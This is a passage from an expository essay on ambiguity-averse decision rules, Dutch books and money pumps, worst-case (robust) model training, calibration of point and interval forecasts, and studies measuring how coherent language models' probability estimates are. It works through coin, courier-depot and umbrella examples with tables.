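Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007) keep dynamic consistency and every attitude to ambiguity, but give up consequentialism. The chooser makes the best plan she can before the news, then updates only priors that will not lead her to abandon it. In Siniscalchi's description of one of their rules, the chooser first finds the priors under which her plan is the best available. She then calculates the plan's lowest expected utility, given the news, among those priors. Finally, she updates every prior in her original set under which the plan does at least that well.

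Suppose the chooser knows that the opponent will offer her 21 after the news. Her best plan, worth 1, is to buy the ticket for 49 and keep it. If u is below 0.21, she would do better to sell after a match and keep the ticket after a mismatch, and if u is above 0.79, she would do better to do the reverse. So after a match, she discards the priors with u below 0.21, which leaves her probability for heads between 0.21 and 0.8. The ticket is then worth exactly 21 to her, so she has no reason to depart from her plan. After a mismatch, she discards the priors with u above 0.79 and gets the same range.

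The number 0.21 comes from the opponent's offer. If he had planned to offer 40, then after a match she would have discarded the priors with u below 0.4, and her lowest probability for heads would have been 0.4. For any offer between 20 and 50, her lowest probability for heads after the news is the offer divided by 100. The offer is not evidence about the coin or about U, so it is odd that her beliefs depend on it.

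Her choice also depends on payoffs she can no longer receive. Compare her with someone who has the same set of priors but owns a ticket that pays 100 if U is true. That ticket is worth 20 before the news, so its owner's best plan is to sell it for 21, and she follows it. Once both owners know that H and U match, the two tickets pay the same in every remaining state. The first owner refuses 21 and the second accepts it only because the tickets would have paid differently after a mismatch, and Learning Elimination forbids choices from depending on that difference.

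Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare updating that depends on an earlier choice to the mistake of letting money already spent affect a decision. In their example, a person can pay a cost to raise her prize from 0 to 10 if a ball from the urn with 40 black balls is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, she chooses between a bet on black and a bet on red, each with a prize of 10. When the cost is 3, she pays it and plans to bet on red. When the cost is above 3.33, she does not pay, and she bets on black. In both cases she learns that the ball is not yellow, but her probability for red then ranges from 1/3 to 2/3 if she paid and from 0 to 2/3 if she did not.

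Siniscalchi is not persuaded by the comparison with sunk costs, because the cost only determines which plan is best. The same difference in beliefs would appear if the cost were zero and we compared the two later choices directly. He adds that examples in which consequentialism fails cannot refute a theory that deliberately rejects it. But he thinks the approach has a serious drawback. In a variant of his own, the chooser regards the odds between black and red as known, or nearly so, if a yellow ball would have won her 1, and as unknown if it would have won her nothing, although in both cases she has learned only that the ball is not yellow. Ellsberg and most of his successors took ambiguity to be a feature of a person's information, but under this rule it also depends on prizes that she can no longer win.

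Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended, leads to the same behaviour without changing any probabilities. After the news, the resolute chooser still thinks heads has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and still values the ticket at 20. She refuses 21 for it because she planned to. Resolute choice gives up the assumption that people do at each point what they then prefer, and Elga and Gustafsson's pump also depends on that assumption.

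There is a good argument for her refusal. Under any single prior, a low value after one answer is balanced by a high value after the other, so keeping the ticket after both answers averages 50, while selling it after both brings 21. Keeping is clearly the better policy. But once she has heard "they match", she knows she is not in the other case, so its high value can no longer make up for a low one, and by her own rule she should take the 21. She can refuse only by giving weight to the case that did not happen, or to the mere fact that she had a plan, which Elga compared to a superstition.

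Both versions also require more work. Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that a person with a single prior can wait for the news and then work out what to do in that situation alone. Someone who follows Hanany and Klibanoff has to plan for every possible piece of news beforehand, and the updating rule then does little more than justify that plan.

### When nobody is running the pump

A defender can also accept the behavior of the naive or sophisticated chooser and deny that it matters. To exploit her, an opponent has to know her set of priors, own the right ticket, and make offers both before and after the right news, and few people ever meet such an opponent. On this view, being exploitable does not make her irrational, just as buying a lock that a burglar could pick does not make its owner unreasonable. Siniscalchi comes close to this when he writes that "no fundamental canon of rationality"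 requires everyone to be uncomfortable with the choices that critics describe.

The defence works against an argument that rests on fear of the opponent, but less well where the loss needs no opponent. In Grünwald and Halpern's prediction problem, the person who applies maxmin after seeing X has an expected loss of 1/2 instead of 1/3, although nobody is betting against her. An investor who buys a share, hears news that makes its prospects harder to judge, and sells at a low price has made the same two trades as the chooser with the ticket, even if the people she traded with had never heard of her.

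Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not need an opponent either, since their test is only whether she would regret her choices on reflection. Their explanation of ambiguity aversion also counts against this defence. On their account, people who are offered a bet on a horse or a used car in everyday life are right to suspect that the other side knows more or can change the odds. They carry this caution into experiments with urns, where it is a mistake because nobody can change the odds. An opponent who justifies her caution could therefore also pump her, and assuming that there is no opponent removes this danger along with the main justification for caution.

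Siniscalchi doubts that so many experimental subjects, in several countries and age groups, are misapplying a habit, and he cites experiments that tried to control for it. His reply is evidence about how common ambiguity aversion is, but it doesn't settle whether the caution is reasonable, because mistakes can be common, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein say about sunk costs.

A better answer starts from a point that Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede. In their 2009 rejoinder to their critics, they credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Truman Bewley with exposing important weaknesses in economics and game theory, whose Bayesian method does not say what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. The chooser in the coin example has this problem. She can escape every pump by adopting a single value for u, but 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all protect her equally well, and the argument from pumps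 gives her no reason to prefer one. If she adopts 0.8 and U turns out to be true only 20 per cent of the time in cases like this one, she will pay up to 80 for tickets that are worth 20 on average. Her single prior exposes her to every seller who knows more about U than she does, and she will probably never meet the scheme it protects her from.

Maxmin may still be the wrong response to thin evidence. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), Klaus Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion fail to explain Ellsberg's choices as rational. He argues that a rational person under ambiguity looks for robust choices, and that which choice is robust depends on the other options available. She may therefore break the usual rules of consistency across different sets of options. If he is right, she has no fixed ranking of options, so Elga and Gustafsson's proof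 cannot apply to her. In his view, theorists arrive at ambiguity aversion, which he calls a "semi-rational response", when they force her choices to be consistent.

### What each defence gives up

| Defence | Premise given up | Result in the coin example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning around one's later choices | Plans that are best before the news remain best after it | She refuses the ticket at 49 and loses nothing | She passes up a ticket she values at 50, and an owner will pay up to 29 to avoid free news |
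| Widening the set until it is rectangular | A known chance stays known when news is expected | She values the ticket at 20 before and after the news, so she refuses it at 49 | The fair coin's odds become unknown, and other news can still cause the loss |
| Updating that protects the plan | After news, only payoffs that are still possible matter | She buys the ticket and keeps it | Her probability for heads depends on the price she is offered and on payoffs she can no longer receive |
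| Resolute choice | People do at each point what they then prefer | She buys the ticket and refuses 21 | She acts against her own current valuation for the sake of an earlier plan |
| Denying that exploitability matters | Someone who can be pumped is irrational | A naive chooser would lose 28, but nobody makes the offers | She has no protection if news and trades happen to arrive in that order |

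## What probability a robustly trained model reports

The chooser in the coin example lost money because the worst prior for her ticket changed when the news arrived. A model trained against a worst-case distribution does not search for a worst prior after training. The set of distributions affects its reports only through the parameters that training selected. Those reports are coherent in de Finetti's sense, but they can be far from the event's actual frequency.

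### The best reply to the worst distribution

A loss function is proper if someone who thinks an event has probability r expects the lowest loss when she reports r. If no other report does as well, the loss is strictly proper. Log loss is a common example. A model that reports q loses −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, so when the event's true rate is r, its expected loss is

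L(r, q) = −r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q)

The best report is q = r. The loss that remains, H(r) = L(r, r), is the generalised entropy of r, and no predictor with the same information can do better. Under log loss, H is 0 when the outcome is certain and is highest, at 0.693, when r is 0.5.

Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, use this idea to find the best possible predictor for a set U of distributions. Let Q* be the least favourable distribution, which is the one in U with the highest entropy. No model can have a worst-case loss below that entropy, because every model loses at least that much under Q*. If U is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and some technical conditions hold, then one model reaches this bound. It is the best predictor for Q*:

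h*(x) = Q*(event | x)

The argument relies on a 2004 result by Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid, which treats the problem as a game in which one player picks a distribution from U and the other picks a model. At the solution, the players choose Q* and h*. No distribution in U gives h* a higher loss than Q* does, and no other model has a lower loss than h* under Q*. So the robust model h* predicts as though the data came from Q*.

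A set of separate groups is not convex, so engineers have to add mixtures of the groups, as in the two-hospital example. The least favourable distribution may then be a mixture that resembles none of the groups. The result also assumes that the model can represent any function of the input, which real models can do only approximately.

Because h* comes from a single distribution, no Dutch book exists against someone who uses its probabilities as two-sided prices. A classifier whose last step rescales its outputs to sum to 1 has this protection for each input, however it was trained. Worst-case numbers computed separately for each outcome lack this protection.

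### Two groups and one number

Suppose a courier company has two depots, a northern one where 10 per cent of parcels arrive late and a southern one where 50 per cent do. A model must predict whether a parcel will be late but has no features, not even the depot, so it reports the same probability q for every parcel. The table gives its expected log loss for four values of q. Regret is the model's loss at a depot minus the loss of the best predictor for that depot.

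| Report q | Loss, northern | Loss, southern | Worst loss | Worst regret | Average loss if 90% of parcels are northern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.413 |
| 0.14 | 0.332 | 1.058 | 1.058 | 0.365 | 0.405 |
| 0.28 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.102 | 0.464 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.693 |

If nine parcels in ten come from the northern depot, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, and an ordinarily trained model reports 0.14. Worst-case training covers every mixture of the depots, so the rate can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Entropy is highest at 0.5, so the least favourable distribution consists entirely of southern parcels, and the model reports 0.5. Any other report would raise its loss at the southern depot above 0.693.

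Engineers can minimise the worst regret instead. Regret is equal at the two depots when

0.4 ln(q / (1 − q)) = H(0.1) − H(0.5) = −0.368

which gives a q of about 0.28. Regret leaves out the loss that nobody can avoid. Half the southern parcels are late, so even the best predictor for them loses 0.693. Worst-case loss counts all of this against the model, and training accepts a much higher loss on northern parcels to avoid adding anything to it.

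The reported probability also depends on the loss function. With squared error, minimizing worst-case loss gives 0.5, as it does with log loss, but minimizing worst-case regret gives 0.3. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, use a family of strictly proper losses for situations in which a missed event and a false alarm are not equally bad. Each loss has a parameter c between 0 and 1, and its entropy is highest when the event's rate is c. For the depots, the robust report is therefore the rate between 0.1 and 0.5 that is closest to c. If c is 0.3 the model reports 0.3, and if c is 0.9 it reports 0.5. Engineers can therefore get any report in the range by choosing c, with the same data and the same set U.

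The model's pessimism is about its own loss, so it can either raise or lower the probability the model reports for the event. Under worst-case log loss, a model trained on rates of 0.1 and 0.5 reports 0.5, the highest rate in the range. With rates of 0.5 and 0.9 it also reports 0.5, which is now the lowest, and with rates of 0.3 and 0.7 it reports 0.5, which is neither. The reported probability alone is therefore not enough to tell whether it is a lower price, an upper price or something in between.

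Even when the model is told which depot a parcel comes from, the worst-case objective does not determine a single report for northern parcels. The best report for southern parcels is still 0.5, with a loss of 0.693. For northern parcels, any report between about 0.001 and 0.5 keeps the loss there at or below 0.693, so all these reports give the same worst-case loss. The least favourable distribution contains no northern parcels, and the formula for h* does not determine the report for an input that never occurs under Q*. Fröhlich and Williamson therefore state their version of the result only for cases in which every input has positive probability under Q*. An algorithm may still settle on 0.1 for northern parcels, but the objective does not require it.

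### Betting against the model's number

Suppose the company uses the model's reported price to buy and sell tickets that pay 1 if a given parcel is late. The table gives the company's average loss per ticket when an opponent trades one ticket on each parcel.

| Price | Opponent knows that 90% of parcels are northern | Opponent also sees each parcel's depot | Opponent knows the mix, and it is the worst one for the company |
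|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.36 |
| 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.184 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

At a price of 0.5, the opponent sells the company a ticket on every parcel and gains 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36 per ticket on average. The company loses on average to a better-informed opponent, but this is not a sure loss, since any ticket may pay out and bring the company a profit of 0.5.

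The robust price is the worst in every column of the table, including the last, where the mix is least favourable. Training protected the model against high log loss, not against betting losses. The average loss on a ticket is the distance between the price and the true rate, so the price with the smallest worst-case betting loss is 0.3, halfway between the two rates. Minimising worst-case regret under squared error also gives 0.3.

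Regret under log loss also measures a betting loss. Suppose an opponent who knows the true rate r bets all his money each time at the odds that q implies, putting a share r on the event and 1 − r on its complement. His money is multiplied by r/q if the event happens and by (1 − r)/(1 − q) if it does not, so its logarithm grows on average by the model's regret per bet. If the model reports 0.5 for northern parcels, its regret is 0.368 and the opponent's money typically grows by about 44 per cent per bet. If the model reports 0.28, the money typically grows by about 11 per cent per bet at either depot.

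Ordinary training does not make the company safe either. At a price of 0.14, an opponent who sees the depots sells tickets on northern parcels and buys tickets on southern ones, for an average gain of 0.072. The price is fair on average only while the mix of parcels stays as it was in training. If all the parcels start coming from the southern depot, an opponent who notices can buy at 0.14 and gain an average of 0.36 per ticket.

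### Calibration when the data can come from several distributions

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines predictions as calibrated on a finite set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose 900 northern and 100 southern parcels arrive late at exactly their respective rates, for a total of 140 late parcels. Reporting 0.14 for each parcel is calibrated because the predictions add up to 140, but reporting 0.5 is not, because they add up to 500.

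Höltgen shows that if predictions are calibrated on every set of cases that have the same utility for a decision-maker, the total utility she expects equals the total she receives. The company that buys a ticket on each of the 1,000 parcels at 0.5 expects to break even, but it pays 500 and collects 140. It would have broken even at a calibrated price.

Grünwald and Halpern state the connection with betting more strongly. If a forecaster is calibrated, someone who takes bets that look favourable according to her forecasts cannot lose in the long run, and if her forecasts are not calibrated, some bets that look favourable lose money. This guarantee assumes that the bettor chooses bets from the forecasts alone, so it does not cover the company when its opponent picks the parcels. A report of 0.14 is calibrated over all parcels but not at either depot separately, so the opponent who sees the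 depots still wins 0.072 a ticket.

The robust model is calibrated under its least favourable distribution, since h* consists of that distribution's probabilities. Verma and colleagues studied what happens under the other distributions in the set. Under any proper loss, a model's expected loss is the sum of its calibration error and its refinement error. Calibration error is the extra loss caused by the gap between what the model reports and how often the event then happens. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after correcting every report to the observed frequency. When the robust model reports 0.5, the two depots have the same loss, but it is split differently between these two errors.

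| Depot | Calibration error | Refinement error | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Southern | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Verma and colleagues prove that the calibration error under any distribution Q in the set is at most the entropy of Q* minus the entropy of Q. For northern parcels, this limit is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, and the model reaches it. The more predictable a group is compared with the least favourable distribution, the worse the model's calibration for that group can be. Under equal worst-case treatment, the same reported probability can therefore mean different things for different groups, and Verma and colleagues warn hospitals that share a model about this.

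They describe the problem as fundamental to learning from several distributions, but it arises only when the groups have different event rates for the same input. Suppose the depots differ only in how many long journeys they handle, and journeys of the same length are equally likely to end late from either one. If the model sees the journey's length, its best report for each length is the same under every mixture. As long as the least favourable mixture contains every length, the robust model is calibrated at both depots. Better features can therefore remove the disparity, though engineers often use robust training because they lack those features.

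Verma and colleagues suggest two remedies. Engineers can choose a set U in which the entropies differ little, which limits the calibration error but also reduces the variation the set covers. Or they can correct the model's reports after training with data from the distribution it will face. For the depots, this correction turns 0.5 into 0.14 when nine parcels in ten are northern, as ordinary training would have done. If the model has useful features, the correction keeps some benefit of robust training, because it changes the reported probabilities without reducing the model's ability to tell cases apart. But it gives up the protection against a change in the mix.

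Past calibration is good evidence about future cases only if both come from the same population. Höltgen's bound implies that if a predictor's average error over a whole population is 0.2, fewer than 0.4 per cent of all possible samples of 500 cases would show an error below 0.05. A good test result on 500 cases is thus strong evidence about that population, but it is no evidence about the different populations that robust training is meant for.

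### What it means for an interval to be calibrated

A model could report an interval instead, such as 0.1 to 0.5 for every parcel. The obvious test is whether the number of late parcels lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. For 1,000 parcels, any number from 100 to 500 passes. Grünwald and Halpern call the obvious extension of calibration to sets of probabilities a very weak requirement. A model that reports 0 to 1 for every case passes even without any information about the subject.

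They propose a stronger requirement, sharp calibration, which an updating rule meets if it is calibrated and no other calibrated rule gives sets that are never wider and sometimes narrower. The rule that reports 0 to 1 fails this requirement whenever a narrower calibrated rule exists. They prove that if the set of priors is convex and rectangular, updating every prior by Bayes' rule is sharply calibrated. If the set is convex but not rectangular, the sharply calibrated rule may have to treat some pieces of news as equivalent, or ignore the news altogether.

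In the coin example, updating every prior is not sharply calibrated. After the referee says whether the coin and U match, a chooser who updates every prior gives heads a probability from 0.2 to 0.8. A chooser who ignores the referee keeps reporting 0.5. That report is calibrated, because under every prior in the set the coin lands heads half the time when pooled over the referee's two possible answers, and it is narrower than the interval.

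However, the narrower forecast gives less protection against an informed opponent. If U has a probability of 0.2 and the opponent knows it, he can wait until he hears "they match", when heads has a probability of 0.2, and sell the forecaster a ticket that pays 1 on heads for just under 0.5. He gains almost 0.30 on average. Someone who buys only at or below 0.2 and sells only at or above 0.8 loses nothing on average to him. Similarly, a company that buys tickets on late parcels at 0.1 and sells them at 0.5 loses nothing on average to an opponent who sees the depots, whatever the mix, but it makes no trades at prices in between. The company can lose on average if a third depot opens where 70 per cent of parcels are late, or if the opponent can see which individual parcels are in trouble.

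### A fair premium for the user's loss

Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration for sets by imagining that the forecaster insures the user. The user receives a set of probabilities, takes the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set, and pays the forecaster a premium equal to that worst-case expected loss. The forecaster covers whatever loss occurs. The forecast is sub-calibrated if the expected value of the loss minus the premium is zero or less under every distribution the data may come from, so that premiums cover losses on average. It is calibrated if the highest of these expected values is exactly zero.

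In their example, a person must decide whether to carry an umbrella without knowing which of two countries she is in. Getting wet is a loss of 0.9, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1. In country A, 40 per cent of days start cloudy, and it rains on 95 per cent of cloudy days and 5 per cent of sunny ones. In country B, 90 per cent of days start cloudy, and the rates of rain are 85 and 15 per cent.

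Country A is the least favourable distribution, so the robust single forecast gives A's rain probabilities everywhere. She then carries an umbrella only on cloudy days. If the forecast instead gives intervals of 0.85 to 0.95 for cloudy days and 0.05 to 0.15 for sunny days, she always carries one.

| Forecast | Expected loss in A | Premium in A | Expected loss in B | Premium in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
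| A's probabilities | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Intervals | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

The single forecast has a worst-case loss of 0.029, against 0.059 for the interval forecast. But in country B, a forecaster using the single forecast collects premiums of 0.009 a day and pays out 0.027, a shortfall of 0.018. Fröhlich and Williamson give the shortfall as 0.011, although the rates and costs they state imply 0.018. The interval forecast leads to worse decisions here but never underestimates their loss. When the data come from one known distribution, the same forecast is best both for making decisions and for estimating their loss.

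Fröhlich and Williamson prove that a forecast consisting of every prior updated on the input is calibrated for any loss function. If a forecaster with the same information reports a narrower set for some input and no wider set for any other, her premiums are too low for some loss function. If she reports a wider set, her premiums are always high enough, so this test does not penalise a forecaster for being too vague.

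They also trained models to see whether these differences appear in real data. One task was to use demographic information from the American Community Survey to predict whether a person had a job, with the 50 states as groups. The models were deliberately simple, each a linear function of the features converted into a probability. The set-valued forecast consisted of 50 separate models, one for each state. The table gives the average loss on new data in the state where it was highest. A false alarm counts as a loss of c and a missed event as a loss of 1 − c.

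| Training method | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, log loss | 0.0487 | 0.1120 | 0.1337 | 0.0709 |
| Group-robust, log loss | 0.0476 | 0.1104 | 0.1331 | 0.0632 |
| Group-robust, loss matched to c | 0.0463 | 0.1050 | 0.1294 | 0.0579 |
| Set of 50 models | 0.0504 | 0.1267 | 0.1440 | 0.0609 |

The model trained for the costs it would face did best in every column, usually by a small margin. The set of 50 models led to the highest costs in three of the four. The order was reversed on the calibration test, where the set was sub-calibrated in nearly all cases, while the single-number models, including the robust ones, sometimes badly underestimated the costs of the decisions they recommended. The worst underestimates came from a third dataset, in which the models had to detect earrings in photographs of faces.

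Fröhlich and Williamson intended these experiments to show that such failures can happen, and we cannot infer from the results how common they are in large neural networks. Höltgen points out that modern models with very many parameters often need a separate correction to become calibrated, even after ordinary training. Measuring the effect of robust training on such a network would therefore require comparing it with the same network trained in the ordinary way on the same data.

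### Why one score does not produce an interval

A model is trained to minimize loss, so it will learn to report honest intervals only if some score rewards them. Fröhlich and Williamson score a set of probabilities by the loss of the action that a maxmin user takes after seeing it. If the model reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.5 and the user must choose a single number under log loss, she will choose 0.5. Her worst-case score is then the same as if the model had reported 0.5. Under their conditions, the best single number does as well as the best set for any strictly proper loss chosen in advance, so training does not favor sets.

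An interval becomes useful when the model has many users with different loss functions. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that, for any other constant forecast, the true set of distributions scores better under some loss function. That loss function depends on the forecast, so no single one scores the true set better than every other forecast.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes several proofs that no continuous score for sets of probabilities can make honest reporting the unique best policy while also ensuring that forecasts are calibrated and that no other forecast does better in every state. Fröhlich and Williamson avoid this conflict by weakening the requirement on honest reporting and by tying each score to a particular decision and a particular model of the data. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, describes a set of opinions by the gambles it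 makes acceptable. His scores average two kinds of error, accepting gambles that are in fact bad and failing to accept ones that are in fact good. A forecaster who reports 0 to 1 for everything avoids the first error but makes the second as often as possible.

Some current methods build intervals without training a model to report them. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained classifier and raises and lowers its probability for one outcome, stopping in each direction when the training data become less than a chosen fraction α as likely as under the original model. The two stopping points are the ends of the interval. Hofman and colleagues evaluate the intervals by how narrow they are and by coverage, which is how often the true probabilities lie in the reported set.

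This kind of interval narrows as the engineers collect more data, but it does not allow for a change in where the data come from. If 14 of 100 training parcels were late and α is 0.15, the interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.22. With 1,400 late parcels out of 10,000 and the same α, it runs from 0.133 to 0.147 and contains neither depot's rate. A company that buys at 0.133 and sells at 0.147 loses about 0.065 a parcel to an opponent who can see which depot each parcel comes from, compared with 0.072 if it trades at 0.14.

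## When a model's numbers are quoted as prices

A robustly trained model loses its protection from Dutch books if engineers work out a worst case for each label separately, or if users ask it related questions one at a time.

### A separate worst case for each label

Suppose the courier company delivers in four regions, and every parcel arrives in the morning, the afternoon or the evening.

| Region | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
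|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Coast | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Hills | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Valley | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Lowest rate (lower probability) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Highest rate (upper probability) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The rates in each region add up to 1. The lowest rates for the three times of day add up to 0.60, because each comes from a different region, and the highest add up to 1.35. The company trades three tickets on each parcel, one for each time of day, and a ticket pays 1 if the parcel arrives at that time.

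| Company's trades | Money paid or received for the tickets | Result whenever the parcel arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Buys all three at the highest rates | Pays 1.35 | −0.35 |
| Sells all three at the lowest rates | Receives 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Buys all three at the lowest rates | Pays 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Sells all three at the highest rates | Receives 1.35 | +0.35 |

If the company only buys at the lowest rates and sells at the highest, its prices meet Walley's condition, so no combination of its trades loses money for certain. It can still lose money on a particular parcel. If it buys the morning ticket for 0.25 and sells the afternoon ticket for 0.45, it loses 0.80 when the parcel comes in the afternoon.

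Worst-case training can directly produce numbers that guarantee a loss when used as prices. Suppose engineers train three yes/no models with no input features, one for each time of day, to minimise the worst log loss over all mixtures of the regions. As with the late parcels, each model's output is the rate in its range closest to 0.5, so the three outputs are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. A company that buys tickets at these prices loses 0.35 on every set.

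A single model for all three labels avoids this. Some mixture of the four regions has equal shares of morning, afternoon and evening parcels. This mixture has the highest entropy, so the model reports one third for each label. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives a similar result for a family of worst-case classifiers. Under log loss, the worst-case distribution over the labels equals the classifier's own probabilities, so those probabilities add up to 1.

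Models trained in other ways can also give inconsistent probabilities when people ask about each label separately. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities. When the auditors asked about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. A company that bought a ticket on each label at those prices would lose at least 0.14 per set of three on average.

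### The largest guaranteed profit

The linear program that checks for a sure loss has no finite answer once one exists. To measure how incoherent a set of prices is, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, cap his total stake at one unit. If the model gives event i the probability p_i, the opponent's largest guaranteed profit is

maximum over b, with |b_1| + … + |b_n| ≤ 1, of the minimum over outcomes j of Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i)

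Here b_i is the number of tickets on event i that the opponent buys, or sells if b_i is negative, and M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The profit is zero exactly when the prices are coherent. When the three prices are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, the opponent does best by selling a third of a ticket on each label, for a guaranteed profit of 0.35/3, or about 0.117.

Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit is also the distance between the model's prices and the nearest coherent ones:

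minimum over probability distributions π of the maximum over events i of |π(E_i) − p_i|

The opponent's expected profit from any set of bets under a distribution is an average of his profits in the separate outcomes, so no distribution is worse for him than the worst single outcome. By the minimax theorem, we can then choose the distribution first and the bets second without changing the profit he can guarantee. Once he knows the distribution, he puts his whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability, and his expected profit is the size of that gap. In the example, the nearest coherent prices are about 0.383, 0.333 and 0.283, each 0.117 below the original.

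One model in the study gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two numbers should add up to the third, but they fall short by about 0.033. If the model's probabilities are used as prices, an opponent who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes 0.011 for certain.

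### How incoherent language models are

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date, 100 stock-days in all. They showed each of 15 language models a stock's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, without naming the stock, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session, as happens when different users ask different questions. Including variants of the experiment, they collected 365,100 answers.

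Most of the variants used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that predates the sample. The guaranteed profit from betting against its prices averaged 0.002 per unit staked. It was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The models gave four decimal places, so rounding can add at most 0.00005, which is too little to explain these profits.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models. The average profit against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, was 0.199. An opponent who staked 1,000 units would be guaranteed a profit of about 2 units against GPT-OSS-120B's prices and about 199 against Mistral Small 3.2's. These profits are hypothetical measures of incoherence, since no one was trading at the models' numbers.

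The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures. But coherence does not make a forecaster accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent.

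Questions that linked several events made the models less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about two stocks jointly, the opponent's average profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower this profit, because the opponent can ignore them, so they also compared question sets of equal size. In the linked sets, four joint events made up one of the single-stock ranges, so their probabilities had to sum to that range's probability. In the other sets, the joint events belonged to different ranges. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets when the questions covered two stocks and 0.0021 higher when they covered two days.

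Irrelevant remarks in the question had a larger effect, in some cases raising the profit about tenfold. Each was a note from the person asking, for example saying that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent. The worst were the ones saying that the person felt optimistic or had a gut feeling that the probability was about 70 per cent. Averaging several answers to the same question helped only a little, because 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. Asking about all 14 events in one question removed nearly all the incoherence.

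Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same difference between separate and joint questions. They asked three models about future events and checked the answers against three rules: the probabilities of exclusive events that cover every possibility must add up to 1, a broader event must be at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. With each question in a separate chat, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. With the questions in one chat, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

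A company that answers each customer in a new session quotes less coherent prices than one that answers them all in the same session. An opponent can pose as several customers, ask one question as each, and combine the answers.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier generation of models against ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured incoherence by the profit an opponent could guarantee against a logarithmic market maker, which changes its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event happens. The two measures can rank the same mistakes differently.

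| Price of an event | Price of its complement | Guaranteed profit, Andrews and Sarkar | Guaranteed profit, Paleka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

In both rows, the sum of the prices differs from 1 by 0.10. The second error is more serious on the logarithmic measure because relative errors matter more near 0 and 1.

Paleka and colleagues counted a test as failed if the profit was at least 0.01, as in the first row. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58 per cent of the tests that paired a question with its negation and 56 per cent of those that paired two wordings of the same question. Whether such failures indicate poor forecasts depends on which rule is tested. Violations of the rule that the probability of "P and Q" equals the probability of P times the probability of Q given P had a correlation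 of 0.92 with the Brier score on these questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

These studies tested general language models, and no one appears to have published a comparable measurement for models trained with a worst-case loss. The courier example shows how such training could make answers to separate questions less coherent, but not how often this happens. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same network, one in the ordinary way and one with a worst-case loss, and ask both the same linked questions.

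### Incoherence as evidence of poor calibration

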